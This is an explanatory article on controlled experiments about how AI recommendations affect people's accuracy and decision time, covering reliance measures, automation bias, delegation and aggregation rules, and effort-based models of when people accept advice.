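# How AI recommendations affect people's accuracy and decision time: findings from controlled experiments

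## How the experiments work and what they measure

An AI recommendation is an answer that a computer model suggests to a person, who then makes the final decision. Doctors get recommendations about diagnoses, lenders about loan applications and recruiters about candidates. The usual argument for this arrangement is that the person can catch the model's mistakes. Researchers in psychology and computer science have tested that argument in controlled experiments, where participants decide cases with or without a recommendation. The researchers record how often participants are right, how long they take, and what they do when the recommendation is wrong.

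Most of this work is recent. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. A successor that AI agents keep up to date, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drew on 420 papers about generative AI by October 2026.

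### A typical experiment

Researchers start with a set of cases whose correct answers they know and a model whose accuracy on those cases they know. They randomly assign participants to groups that differ only in what the researchers want to test, such as whether participants see a recommendation or whether it comes with an explanation. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the difference in treatment is the likely cause.

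*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) followed this pattern with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. In one of its three tasks, participants read a short profile from old US census data (age, education, occupation, weekly hours and so on) and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. After passing a quiz on the rules, participants worked through three practice cases with the answers revealed, then 50 real cases. For each real case, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction with a brief written explanation, and answered again. Depending on their group, they heard from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were small statistical models, and the researchers kept only those that got exactly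 35 of the 50 cases (70%) right. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

Researchers choose how accurate the advice is, and their choice is not always realistic. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a model that was right 86% of the time. But they picked the 16 reviews so that the model was right on eight and wrong on eight. This let them observe many reactions to bad advice, which a good model would rarely give, but it also made the advice no better than chance. People may not follow such advice as often as they would follow a model that is wrong once in twenty cases. Some researchers write the advice themselves instead of using a model. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that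 seven used a simulated AI and 20 had lay participants.

To learn whether recommendations help at all, researchers need a control group that decides without them. The hotel-review experiment had no such group. Its control group got advice without the highlighting of the words behind the model's verdict, so comparing the groups measures the effect of explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba had no group without advice either, and compared people's final answers with their own first ones. That is a weaker baseline than a separate group, because people who know that help is coming may put less effort into a first attempt. Pay also differed between experiments, which may affect how hard people try. Participants got a flat $5.50 in the Japanese experiment, and a base fee plus 12 cents per right answer in the hotel-review one.

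### When the recommendation appears

In an advice-first design, people see the recommendation together with the case. In an answer-first design, they give an answer, then see the recommendation and may change their answer. Psychologists had already used this sequence, under the name "judge-advisor system", to study advice between people. In an on-request design, the recommendation stays hidden until the person asks for it.

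Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, favour advice-first experiments as more realistic, because in many real decisions nobody records an independent human judgement before the AI gives its recommendation. Such an experiment shows how often people follow right and wrong recommendations, but not what a given person would have answered alone. A control group working without the AI provides only an average. The researcher might learn that unaided people get 70% of the cases right, but not whether a particular participant would have got a particular case right.

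Answer-first experiments let researchers see each change of mind, but answering first can also affect how people use the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first guess. The design is also a mild form of cognitive forcing, the name for interfaces that make people think before they see or accept a recommendation. An answer-first experiment may therefore find less blind acceptance than the same people would show at work. Researchers who want to separate good reliance from bad still mostly use this design. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used answer-first and four used advice-first, including a few that used both. The review's selection somewhat favours answer-first experiments, since several of the usual measures need a first answer.

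Of the three designs, only the on-request design shows when people want help. Its results are harder to interpret because people presumably ask more often about cases they find difficult. Comparing cases with and without a request therefore mixes the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the case. Researchers can solve this by randomly assigning which participants have the option to ask. The act of asking may also matter. Raees and Papangelis cite work by Lu and colleagues in which actively seeking a second opinion could influence how people relied on the AI.

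### Accuracy and time

Researchers can judge whether a recommendation improved accuracy by two standards. Augmentation means that people do better with the AI's help than without it, and synergy means that they also do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues, who drew this distinction in 2024, argued that knowing whether there is augmentation may be enough where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where automation is possible, an organisation that gets augmentation without synergy would have made better decisions by using the AI alone.

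Synergy is the harder standard to meet. It is also harder to test, because researchers must run the AI by itself on the same task, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 update include a score for the AI alone. In the pooled figures, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Response time is the time from when the case or the advice appears to when the person answers, and the choice of starting point can change the result. In an advice-first experiment, the clock can start when the case appears, which makes the time directly comparable with a control group's. An answer-first experiment has two intervals, one from the case to the first answer and another from the advice to the final answer. The second interval looks short because it covers only reconsideration. The sum of the two covers two decisions, so it will usually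 look long beside the time of someone who had to answer only once. Small features of the interface can also affect response time. Tsuchiya and Baba made participants identify which features of the profile the AI had emphasised before they could go on. This is a sensible way to ensure that people read the advice, but it would lengthen any measurement that began when the advice appeared.

A measure of "performance" can also include time. Vaccaro and colleagues count a shorter completion time as a better result and pool it with accuracy and quality, so a pooled improvement may partly reflect people finishing sooner. They warn that gains in speed and in accuracy are not equivalent for practical decisions.

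### Agreement and influence

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Both are behaviors, not feelings about the machine, so Schemmer and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust. For example, a customer may distrust a bank's adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when the two initially gave different answers. The definition is limited to initial disagreements because counting every final answer that matches the AI's reveals little about influence. If a participant already thinks a review is fake and the AI agrees, the final answer will match the recommendation even if the participant ignored it.

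On a yes/no question, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. This yields two switching rates:

- the rate of switching to right advice, which is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a right recommendation in which the person adopts the recommendation;
- the rate of switching to wrong advice, which is the share of cases with a right first answer and a wrong recommendation in which the person gives up the right answer.

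Schemmer and colleagues call the rate of switching to right advice "relative AI reliance" (RAIR). Their other measure, "relative self-reliance" (RSR), is how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. On yes/no questions, the rate of switching to wrong advice is therefore one minus RSR. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) gives the standard interpretation that a low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

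Either number can mislead when read alone. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that they could recognise bad advice. But the same participants switched to right advice only 30% of the time, barely more often than they switched to wrong advice (28%). That looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

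Both rates are also undefined for a participant whose first answers always match the AI's, because there are no disagreements to count. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an experiment on identifying birds, assigned such participants a value of 50% for both RAIR and RSR. This is a convention, and other researchers could reasonably exclude them.

### A worked example

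Suppose a person would get 70 of 100 yes/no cases right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 cases, only the AI on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. After seeing the AI's recommendations, the person keeps every answer the AI agrees with. Where they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong.

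| Who is right at first | Cases | Right alone | Right after switching at 60% and 40% | Right if always following | Right with perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 78 | 80 | 90 |

The person gains 12 cases by switching to right advice and loses 4 by switching to wrong advice, finishing with 70 + 12 − 4 = 78. This is augmentation without synergy, because 78 is higher than the person's initial 70 but lower than the 80 they would have scored by following every recommendation. The most they could have scored by switching is 90, by following only the right recommendations, because both the person and the AI were wrong on the other ten cases.

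More generally, if *r* is the rate of switching to right advice and *w* the rate of switching to wrong advice, the final score is 70 + 20*r* − 10*w*. Someone who settled every disagreement by coin toss would score 75 on average, five more than alone. Augmentation therefore doesn't show that people can tell good advice from bad, because they can improve without that ability if the AI is more accurate than they are. Synergy, a score above 80, requires 2*r* − *w* to be greater than 1, so a person who switched to wrong advice 40% of the time would have to switch to right advice more than 70% of the time.

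The example also shows that agreement can overstate the AI's influence. The person's final answers match the AI's on 86 of the 100 cases, but 70 of those matches (the 60 cases where both were right and the 10 where both were wrong) existed before any advice appeared. The person switched to the AI's answer in 16 of the 30 cases where they disagreed, or 53%. Results were similar in a real experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, where participants with a single AI agreed with it on 86% of cases and had a switching rate of 54%.

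An advice-first experiment on the same person would give a different result, even if the person behaved identically. The researcher would see that the person's final answers matched 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, and would report over-reliance of 70%. The first answers, which this design doesn't record, show that the person would have got ten of those 14 wrong anyway and that bad advice spoiled only four right answers. About half of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis count every acceptance of a wrong recommendation, while about half follow Schemmer and colleagues and count only those that replaced a right answer. On the narrower count, the person over-relied in four of the ten cases where the first answer was right, or 40%. Two published rates of over-reliance may therefore differ because the studies define it differently, even if people behaved the same way.

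Guo and colleagues instead define these words by comparing a person's overall rate of following the AI with the best possible rate. In the example, an ideal decision-maker would side with the AI on 20 of the 30 disagreements, and the person does so on 16. The person therefore under-relies on the AI, despite having accepted four pieces of bad advice. Their method also splits the 12-point shortfall from the perfect score of 90 into two parts. If the person had switched 16 times, always to correct advice, the score would have been 86, so 4 points were lost by switching too seldom and 8 by switching on the wrong cases. The split is useful because the two faults need different remedies, and urging this person to trust the AI more would not address the larger one. Guo and colleagues set their benchmark at the best score possible with the information the person has, however, and if nothing in a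 case shows that the AI is wrong, even an ideal reasoner would score below 90.

### Early experiments

The research grew out of aviation, where computers were taking over tasks such as detecting faults and planning routes. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned that such checklists might solve some problems and create others, and presented results from a flight simulation. The trade publication Aviation Today (2000), probably describing the same experiment, reported that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft.

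Later in the decade, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights and described "automation bias", the use of automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid fails to report it, from commission errors, in which people act on a false prompt. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, which is a good reason to measure what people do as well as what they think.

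Those flights had no control group without the aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment that had one. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges for 100 events that required a response. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to act. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without it. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Even so, the aided students responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, an average of 88.67 against 83.68.

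In the cockpit studies, people accepted too many recommendations. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, on questions such as how well business-school applicants would later perform. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it than people who had not seen it forecast at all, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

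*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used an answer-first design with numerical questions, such as estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph, and measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. People moved further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the model err, while participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* typically had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, so the two results conflict less than the titles suggest.

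## The case for leaving the last word to the person, and the case against

In the experiments described so far, the AI advises and a person decides. Researchers disagree about whether this is the best arrangement. Its defenders argue that the person has information the model lacks, makes different mistakes and can be held responsible for the outcome. Its critics argue that people are poor judges of advice. These critics would rather assign each case to either a person or the AI, or collect both judgements separately and combine them by a rule.

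### The argument for advice

A person who receives advice has more to go on than the model. A doctor may have examined the patient, while the model has only the scan. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) considers a person who reasons perfectly. Such a person would give the recommendation exactly the weight its reliability justifies, and would depart from it only when their own information was strong enough. On average they would do at least as well as the AI alone, so there would be no reason to have the AI decide any case without them.

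People who make mistakes can still correct some of a model's errors if they go wrong on different cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI answers in six datasets, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, political forecasts and criminal rearrest. In five of the six, people's answers resembled other people's more closely than they resembled the AI's, even after allowing for how often each was right.

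However, the room for people to correct the AI can be small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put the same questions separately to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. On one test of deception, people tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI tended to detect technical threats. But across the tasks, the people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The participants were not experts, who would presumably have caught more.

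The remaining argument for giving the person the last word is that a court or a professional body can hold a doctor to account for a diagnosis, but not an algorithm. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Some critics of AI advice agree that people must stay involved. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) start from that premise and ask whether advice is the best way to involve people.

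### The argument against

Critics accept that people have useful knowledge but doubt that they can combine it with a recommendation. Someone who disagrees with the AI has to judge which of them is more likely to be wrong in that particular case, which is a different skill from solving the case. A dermatologist may be good at recognising melanomas but have little idea which of a model's diagnoses are mistaken.

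In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 article from the Radiological Society of North America, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." He and the physician Eric Topol propose giving some cases entirely to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. An earlier experiment with radiologists, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy on some cases. The pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, also fit the case against leaving the last word to the person.

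### Delegating each case to a person or the AI

Under delegation, a routing rule sends each case to a person or to the AI, and whichever receives it decides alone. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) recommends this to avoid over-reliance, since a person who never sees a recommendation cannot follow a bad one.

The simplest routing rule passes a case to a person when the model is unsure. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that this ignores how well the person would do, since there is little point in passing on a hard case if the person will find it even harder. Their alternative, "learning to defer", trains the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, counting the model's answers on the cases it keeps and the person's answers on the rest. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that people then usually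 decide only a small fraction of cases.

Agarwal and colleagues compared delegation with advice in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

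In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability on every statement. When it was 50%, and so gave them no help, they were still right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide the cases where it was confident and people should decide the rest. They tested this on new participants in a second stage.

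| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability on every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its help | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its help | 74.9% |

Delegation scored 2.6 points higher than showing advice on every statement. Once the AI had decided the statements where its confidence was high, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People still improved the results, since the best policy scored 1.6 points more than the AI alone. The researchers also calculated that a statistical formula could reach 75.3% if it had both the AI's probability and the participants' own estimates for every statement. Asking people about every statement would therefore have gained almost nothing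 over delegation.

People contribute less to accuracy as models improve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated this from the earlier participants' accuracy and did not run a new experiment.

Delegation also depends on sorting cases correctly, since the routing rule must identify those on which the AI is likely to fail. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a perfect rule would have found every question that only the people got right, raising accuracy about nine points above the AI's alone. Routing by confidence raised it 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. GPT-5-mini was often as confident when wrong as when right, and on the deception tests its confidence did not predict whether it was right. The same approach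 worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on a single task, checking facts in AI-written sentences. There, the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

### Combining independent judgements

Delegation leaves the automated cases without a human decision, which may be unacceptable where someone must answer for each one. Aggregation keeps a person involved in every case but doesn't show anyone the AI's answer. The version that Berger and colleagues favour, the "hybrid confirmation tree", works as follows for a yes/no question:

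1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If the two agree, their answer is the decision.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently, and that answer is the decision.

This is a majority vote between two people and the AI, except that the second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree. Since two of the three must agree, at least one person always supports the final decision.

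Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and that their errors are unrelated. The rule gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is right too. Its accuracy is *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*. For people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. That would be synergy, since it is more accurate than either a person or the AI alone, but it would require a second person for the 38% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

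In practice, people find many of the same cases difficult, so the second person often repeats the first one's mistake. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. It beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets.

### Ten datasets compared

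*Beyond AI advice* compares the rule with giving people AI advice. Berger and colleagues took ten datasets from eight earlier studies, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every pair of people who had judged it unaided, applied the rule and averaged the results. They compared this average with the accuracy of people who had decided with advice.

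| Task | AI alone correct | Rule's gain over advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second person | Acceptance of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% | Inferred |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% | Observed |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% | Observed |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% | Observed |
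| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% | Observed |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% | Inferred |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% | Observed |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% | Inferred |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% | Observed |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% | Inferred |

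The rule was ahead in all ten tasks, by 0.2 to 6.6 points in the raw averages (the table gives estimates from a statistical model, which differ slightly). The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The evidence for individual tasks is weaker, since four of the ten intervals include zero. The headlines result also depends on the researchers' debatable choice to count "unsure" as a wrong answer. ChatGPT, the AI in that study, was often unsure, which hardly amounts to bad advice.

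To explain the gain, Berger and colleagues needed to know how often people accepted advice they disagreed with. In six datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice, so the researchers could count the changes. In the other four, different people had judged the cases with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer the rate. Suppose 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI on a case, but only 30% of the advised group did. Then 10 of every 40 people who would have disagreed seem to have accepted the advice, a rate of 25%. The researchers calculated this rate for each case, then averaged the rates separately for right and wrong advice.

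The researchers set the inferred acceptance rate to zero when the whole unaided group already agreed with the AI, and when the advised group had moved away from the AI's answer. The first rule lowers the average even though those cases had no disagreement to resolve. The inferred rates are therefore rougher than the observed ones, but the accuracy gains in the table don't depend on them.

Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with a correct recommendation adopted it only 34% of the time. In such cases, the second person in the rule, who had not seen the recommendation, reached the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. When the recommendation was wrong, the people who saw it did better, keeping their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person was correct only 47% of the time.

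In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person and the AI were both right on 60, only the AI on 20 and only the person on 10. At these rates, an advised person would get 60 + 6.8 + 8, or about 75, right, and the rule would get 60 + 14.2 + 4.7, or about 79. The rule does better by four points because the AI is right in most of the disagreements and the rule follows it more often. The AI alone would get 80 right, which is more than either.

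When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people who had the AI's advice and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. The rule was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the rule was about 10 points more accurate than advised people. An organisation that uses people mainly as a safeguard against rare but serious AI errors could reasonably prefer to have the AI advise and let people decide.

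The rule also depends on people being competent at the task. In a further comparison, Berger and colleagues tested it against 16 conditions in which the AI's judgement came with an explanation or a statement of its accuracy. The rule was more accurate in 11, about level in two, and less accurate in three. Those three all involved the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers. On that task, participants who received the AI's advice and were told how accurate the model was did 6 points better than the rule. Three of the 11 wins are also weaker evidence for the rule, because participants in those conditions saw an explanation but not the model's verdict, and so had no recommendation to follow.

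In the studies where the same people worked with and without advice, the rule's performance depended heavily on the second person, who broke the tie. The rule did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when that person came from the least accurate third of participants, and 6 to 17 points better when they came from the most accurate third.

All these results come from recombining old answers, so nobody in the ten datasets knew they were breaking a tie. People might judge differently if they knew. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study closer to practice, done with Britain's National Health Service, in which the AI replaced the second of two readers and specialists settled disagreements. According to Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, the specialists filtered out false alarms but occasionally overruled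 the AI when it had flagged cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected.

### The reply from defenders of advice

Defenders of advice can object first that the rule takes more staff time. A person must work through every case as if there were no AI, and in 20% to 49% of cases a second person must do the same. An organisation that now uses one person per case would save no time and would have to pay for extra hours. The comparison is also between one advised person and a procedure that can use two people, so part of the gain may come from the extra person. A fairer test would let advised people consult a colleague on difficult cases too.

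Berger and colleagues acknowledge the cost and suggest keeping scarce experts for the tie-breaks. The rule looks more attractive where organisations already pay for several opinions. For example, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and the AI could do one of the readings.

The other objection is that someone has to be responsible for the rule. Berger and colleagues stress that a person approves every final decision, but that approval is weak. The first person does not know whether their answer will stand, and nobody has to weigh the two judgements or explain the outcome to the patient.

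The hospital must also choose how high a diagnostic model's probability of cancer has to be to count as a vote for cancer. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues show that with the lowest threshold the AI always votes yes, so one person's suspicion is enough for a positive result, while with the highest it always votes no and both people must agree. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms. A doctor who gets the AI's advice can weigh these risks for each patient, but a hospital that adopts the rule has to weigh them in advance for all patients, and must name someone to be accountable for the choice.

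## The view that people follow advice to save effort

People may follow wrong advice to save effort. Solving a case takes time and thought, while accepting a recommendation takes almost none. Someone may therefore accept advice they could have improved on because the improvement doesn't seem worth the work. On this view, people may over-rely on AI even when they know how often it is wrong.

### The acceptance rule

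Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, set out the model that later work builds on. To train AI systems that would work well with people, they needed to predict which recommendations a person would accept. In their model, a person sees the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used the same model to explain over-reliance.

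Suppose that a right answer earns a reward *g*, a wrong one costs a penalty *b*, and solving the case takes effort worth *c*. The person's payoffs are then:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | *g* | −*b* |
| Solve the case | *g* − *c* | −*b* − *c* |

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right and *h* the probability that the person would be right alone. The rule follows in four steps:

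1. Accepting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average, which equals *p*(*g* + *b*) − *b*.
2. Solving is worth *h*(*g* + *b*) − *b* − *c* on average.
3. Accepting is therefore at least as good when *p*(*g* + *b*) ≥ *h*(*g* + *b*) − *c*.
4. Dividing by *g* + *b* gives *p* ≥ *h* − *c*/(*g* + *b*).

If the effort cost were zero, the person would accept the AI's recommendation whenever the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Effort lowers that threshold by *c*/(*g* + *b*), the effort cost divided by the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. Rewards and penalties count equally, so a 3-pence reward with a 3-pence deduction has the same effect as a 6-pence reward with no deduction.

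In Holstein and colleagues' test of a remedy, the comparison group earned 6 pence for each right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. Suppose one of these participants is right 80% of the time and values the effort of solving a case at 1 penny. Their threshold for accepting advice is 0.80 − 1/6, or about 63%, so they will accept advice from an AI that is right only 64% of the time. Over 100 cases, accepting all the advice earns 384 pence. Solving every case earns 480 pence, or 380 after subtracting 100 for effort. The participant is therefore 4 pence better off accepting, but whoever needed the answers gets 16 more wrong ones.

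In the model, the person already knows both probabilities, so better information about the AI would not change this choice. Holstein and colleagues therefore blame the incentives rather than the person's judgement. They expect the problem to be worst where tasks take a lot of effort and accuracy is weakly rewarded. Their examples are medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where people handle many cases under time pressure.

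### What happens under fixed pay

The threshold falls quickly as the reward shrinks. For the same person, who is right 80% of the time and for whom solving a case costs 1 penny of effort, the rule gives:

| Reward for a right answer | Least accurate AI the person will accept |
|---|---|
| 20 pence | 75% |
| 6 pence | 63% |
| 2 pence | 30% |
| 1.25 pence or less | Any |

Accepting advice from an AI that is right 30% of the time can make sense when there are many possible answers. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, for example, participants had to pick one of 16 labels for a distorted photograph. On a yes/no question, accepting such advice would make no sense, because the person could give the opposite answer and be right 70% of the time.

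As pay depends less on correctness, *g* + *b* approaches zero and the last term of the rule grows without limit. Under pure fixed pay, the formula would divide by zero, but the payoffs can be compared directly. The person gets the same fee either way, but solving takes effort, which lowers its payoff by *c*. Accepting is therefore the best choice if solving takes any effort at all, no matter how inaccurate the AI is or how large the fee is.

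Real participants on fixed pay do not behave like this. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants received a flat fee and still got 64% of their first answers right. In the income task, those advised by a single AI kept their own answer almost half the time when the AI disagreed with them. Something other than pay must have motivated them to do the work.

### What the rule leaves out

The pay may not really have been fixed. On crowdsourcing platforms, a researcher can reject careless work, in which case the worker loses the fee and suffers damage to the approval rating that many studies require. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that the researchers considered an accuracy bonus but found that the wish to have the task approved was enough to get good results. If participants believe that wrong answers could lead to rejection, they face a penalty *b*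 that the description of their pay omits.

People may also enjoy a task or take pride in doing it well, which would make the effort less of a burden or add a private reward for being right. Holstein and colleagues note that career prospects, relations with coworkers and professional commitment also matter at work. The rule could include these motives as extra terms, but it would then be harder to test. Nobody can observe the motives directly, so a suitable guess about someone's pride could explain almost any rate of acceptance.

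The rule also assumes that people know the relevant quantities, but they often misjudge them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how much time and mental effort people expected tasks to take, with and without help, to how much the tasks actually took. On simple tasks, people overestimated the benefits of AI. In the 6-pence example, someone who expected solving to cost 2 pence of effort instead of 1 would accept advice from an AI that was right only 47% of the time.

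Overconfidence, by contrast, makes people less likely to follow advice. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, almost entirely because they overrated their own information. If the person in the 6-pence example were right 80% of the time but believed it was 95%, their threshold would rise from 63% to 78%, which nearly cancels the effect of effort. Saving effort can explain over-reliance, but to explain under-reliance, the rule must also include a mistaken belief or some private reward for solving the case.

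The most important omission is that people can often check advice without solving the whole case. Suppose a person could find out whether the AI's answer was right with effort worth half a penny, and would solve the case only if the answer was wrong. With an AI that is right 64% of the time, checking would be worth about 4.7 pence a case, compared with 3.84 for accepting the answer unchecked and 3.8 for solving the case from scratch. The person would be right about 93% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI alone. Checking would remain the best choice as long as the effort it took was worth less than about 1.4 pence. Under fixed pay, even the easiest check would not be worth the effort.

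### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explaining a recommendation did not reduce over-reliance. The researchers suspected that checking those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 people in total, using a task whose difficulty they could control.

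Participants had to decide which of a maze's four exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right on 80% of the mazes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so a participant could catch the mistake by tracing the line. Participants practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI, before the mazes that counted. Most received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes.

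The first study varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Drawing the route made no difference on easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance. On hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance and, in an unplanned analysis, improved accuracy. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one.

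Part of the rise in over-reliance between easy and medium mazes may not be due to the AI, since someone who gets lost in a larger maze can reach the wrong exit the AI suggested by accident. The comparison between hard mazes with and without the route is stronger evidence, because the mazes were equally difficult for both groups.

The next two studies varied how hard it was to check the AI's suggestions. When the researchers replaced the drawn route with a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", over-reliance rose on both medium and hard mazes, to about the same level as among people given no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the drawn route, but participants had to trace them through the maze themselves. The researchers also made checking easier for another group by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group followed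 a wrong suggestion. The group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people don't follow advice that they can easily see is wrong.

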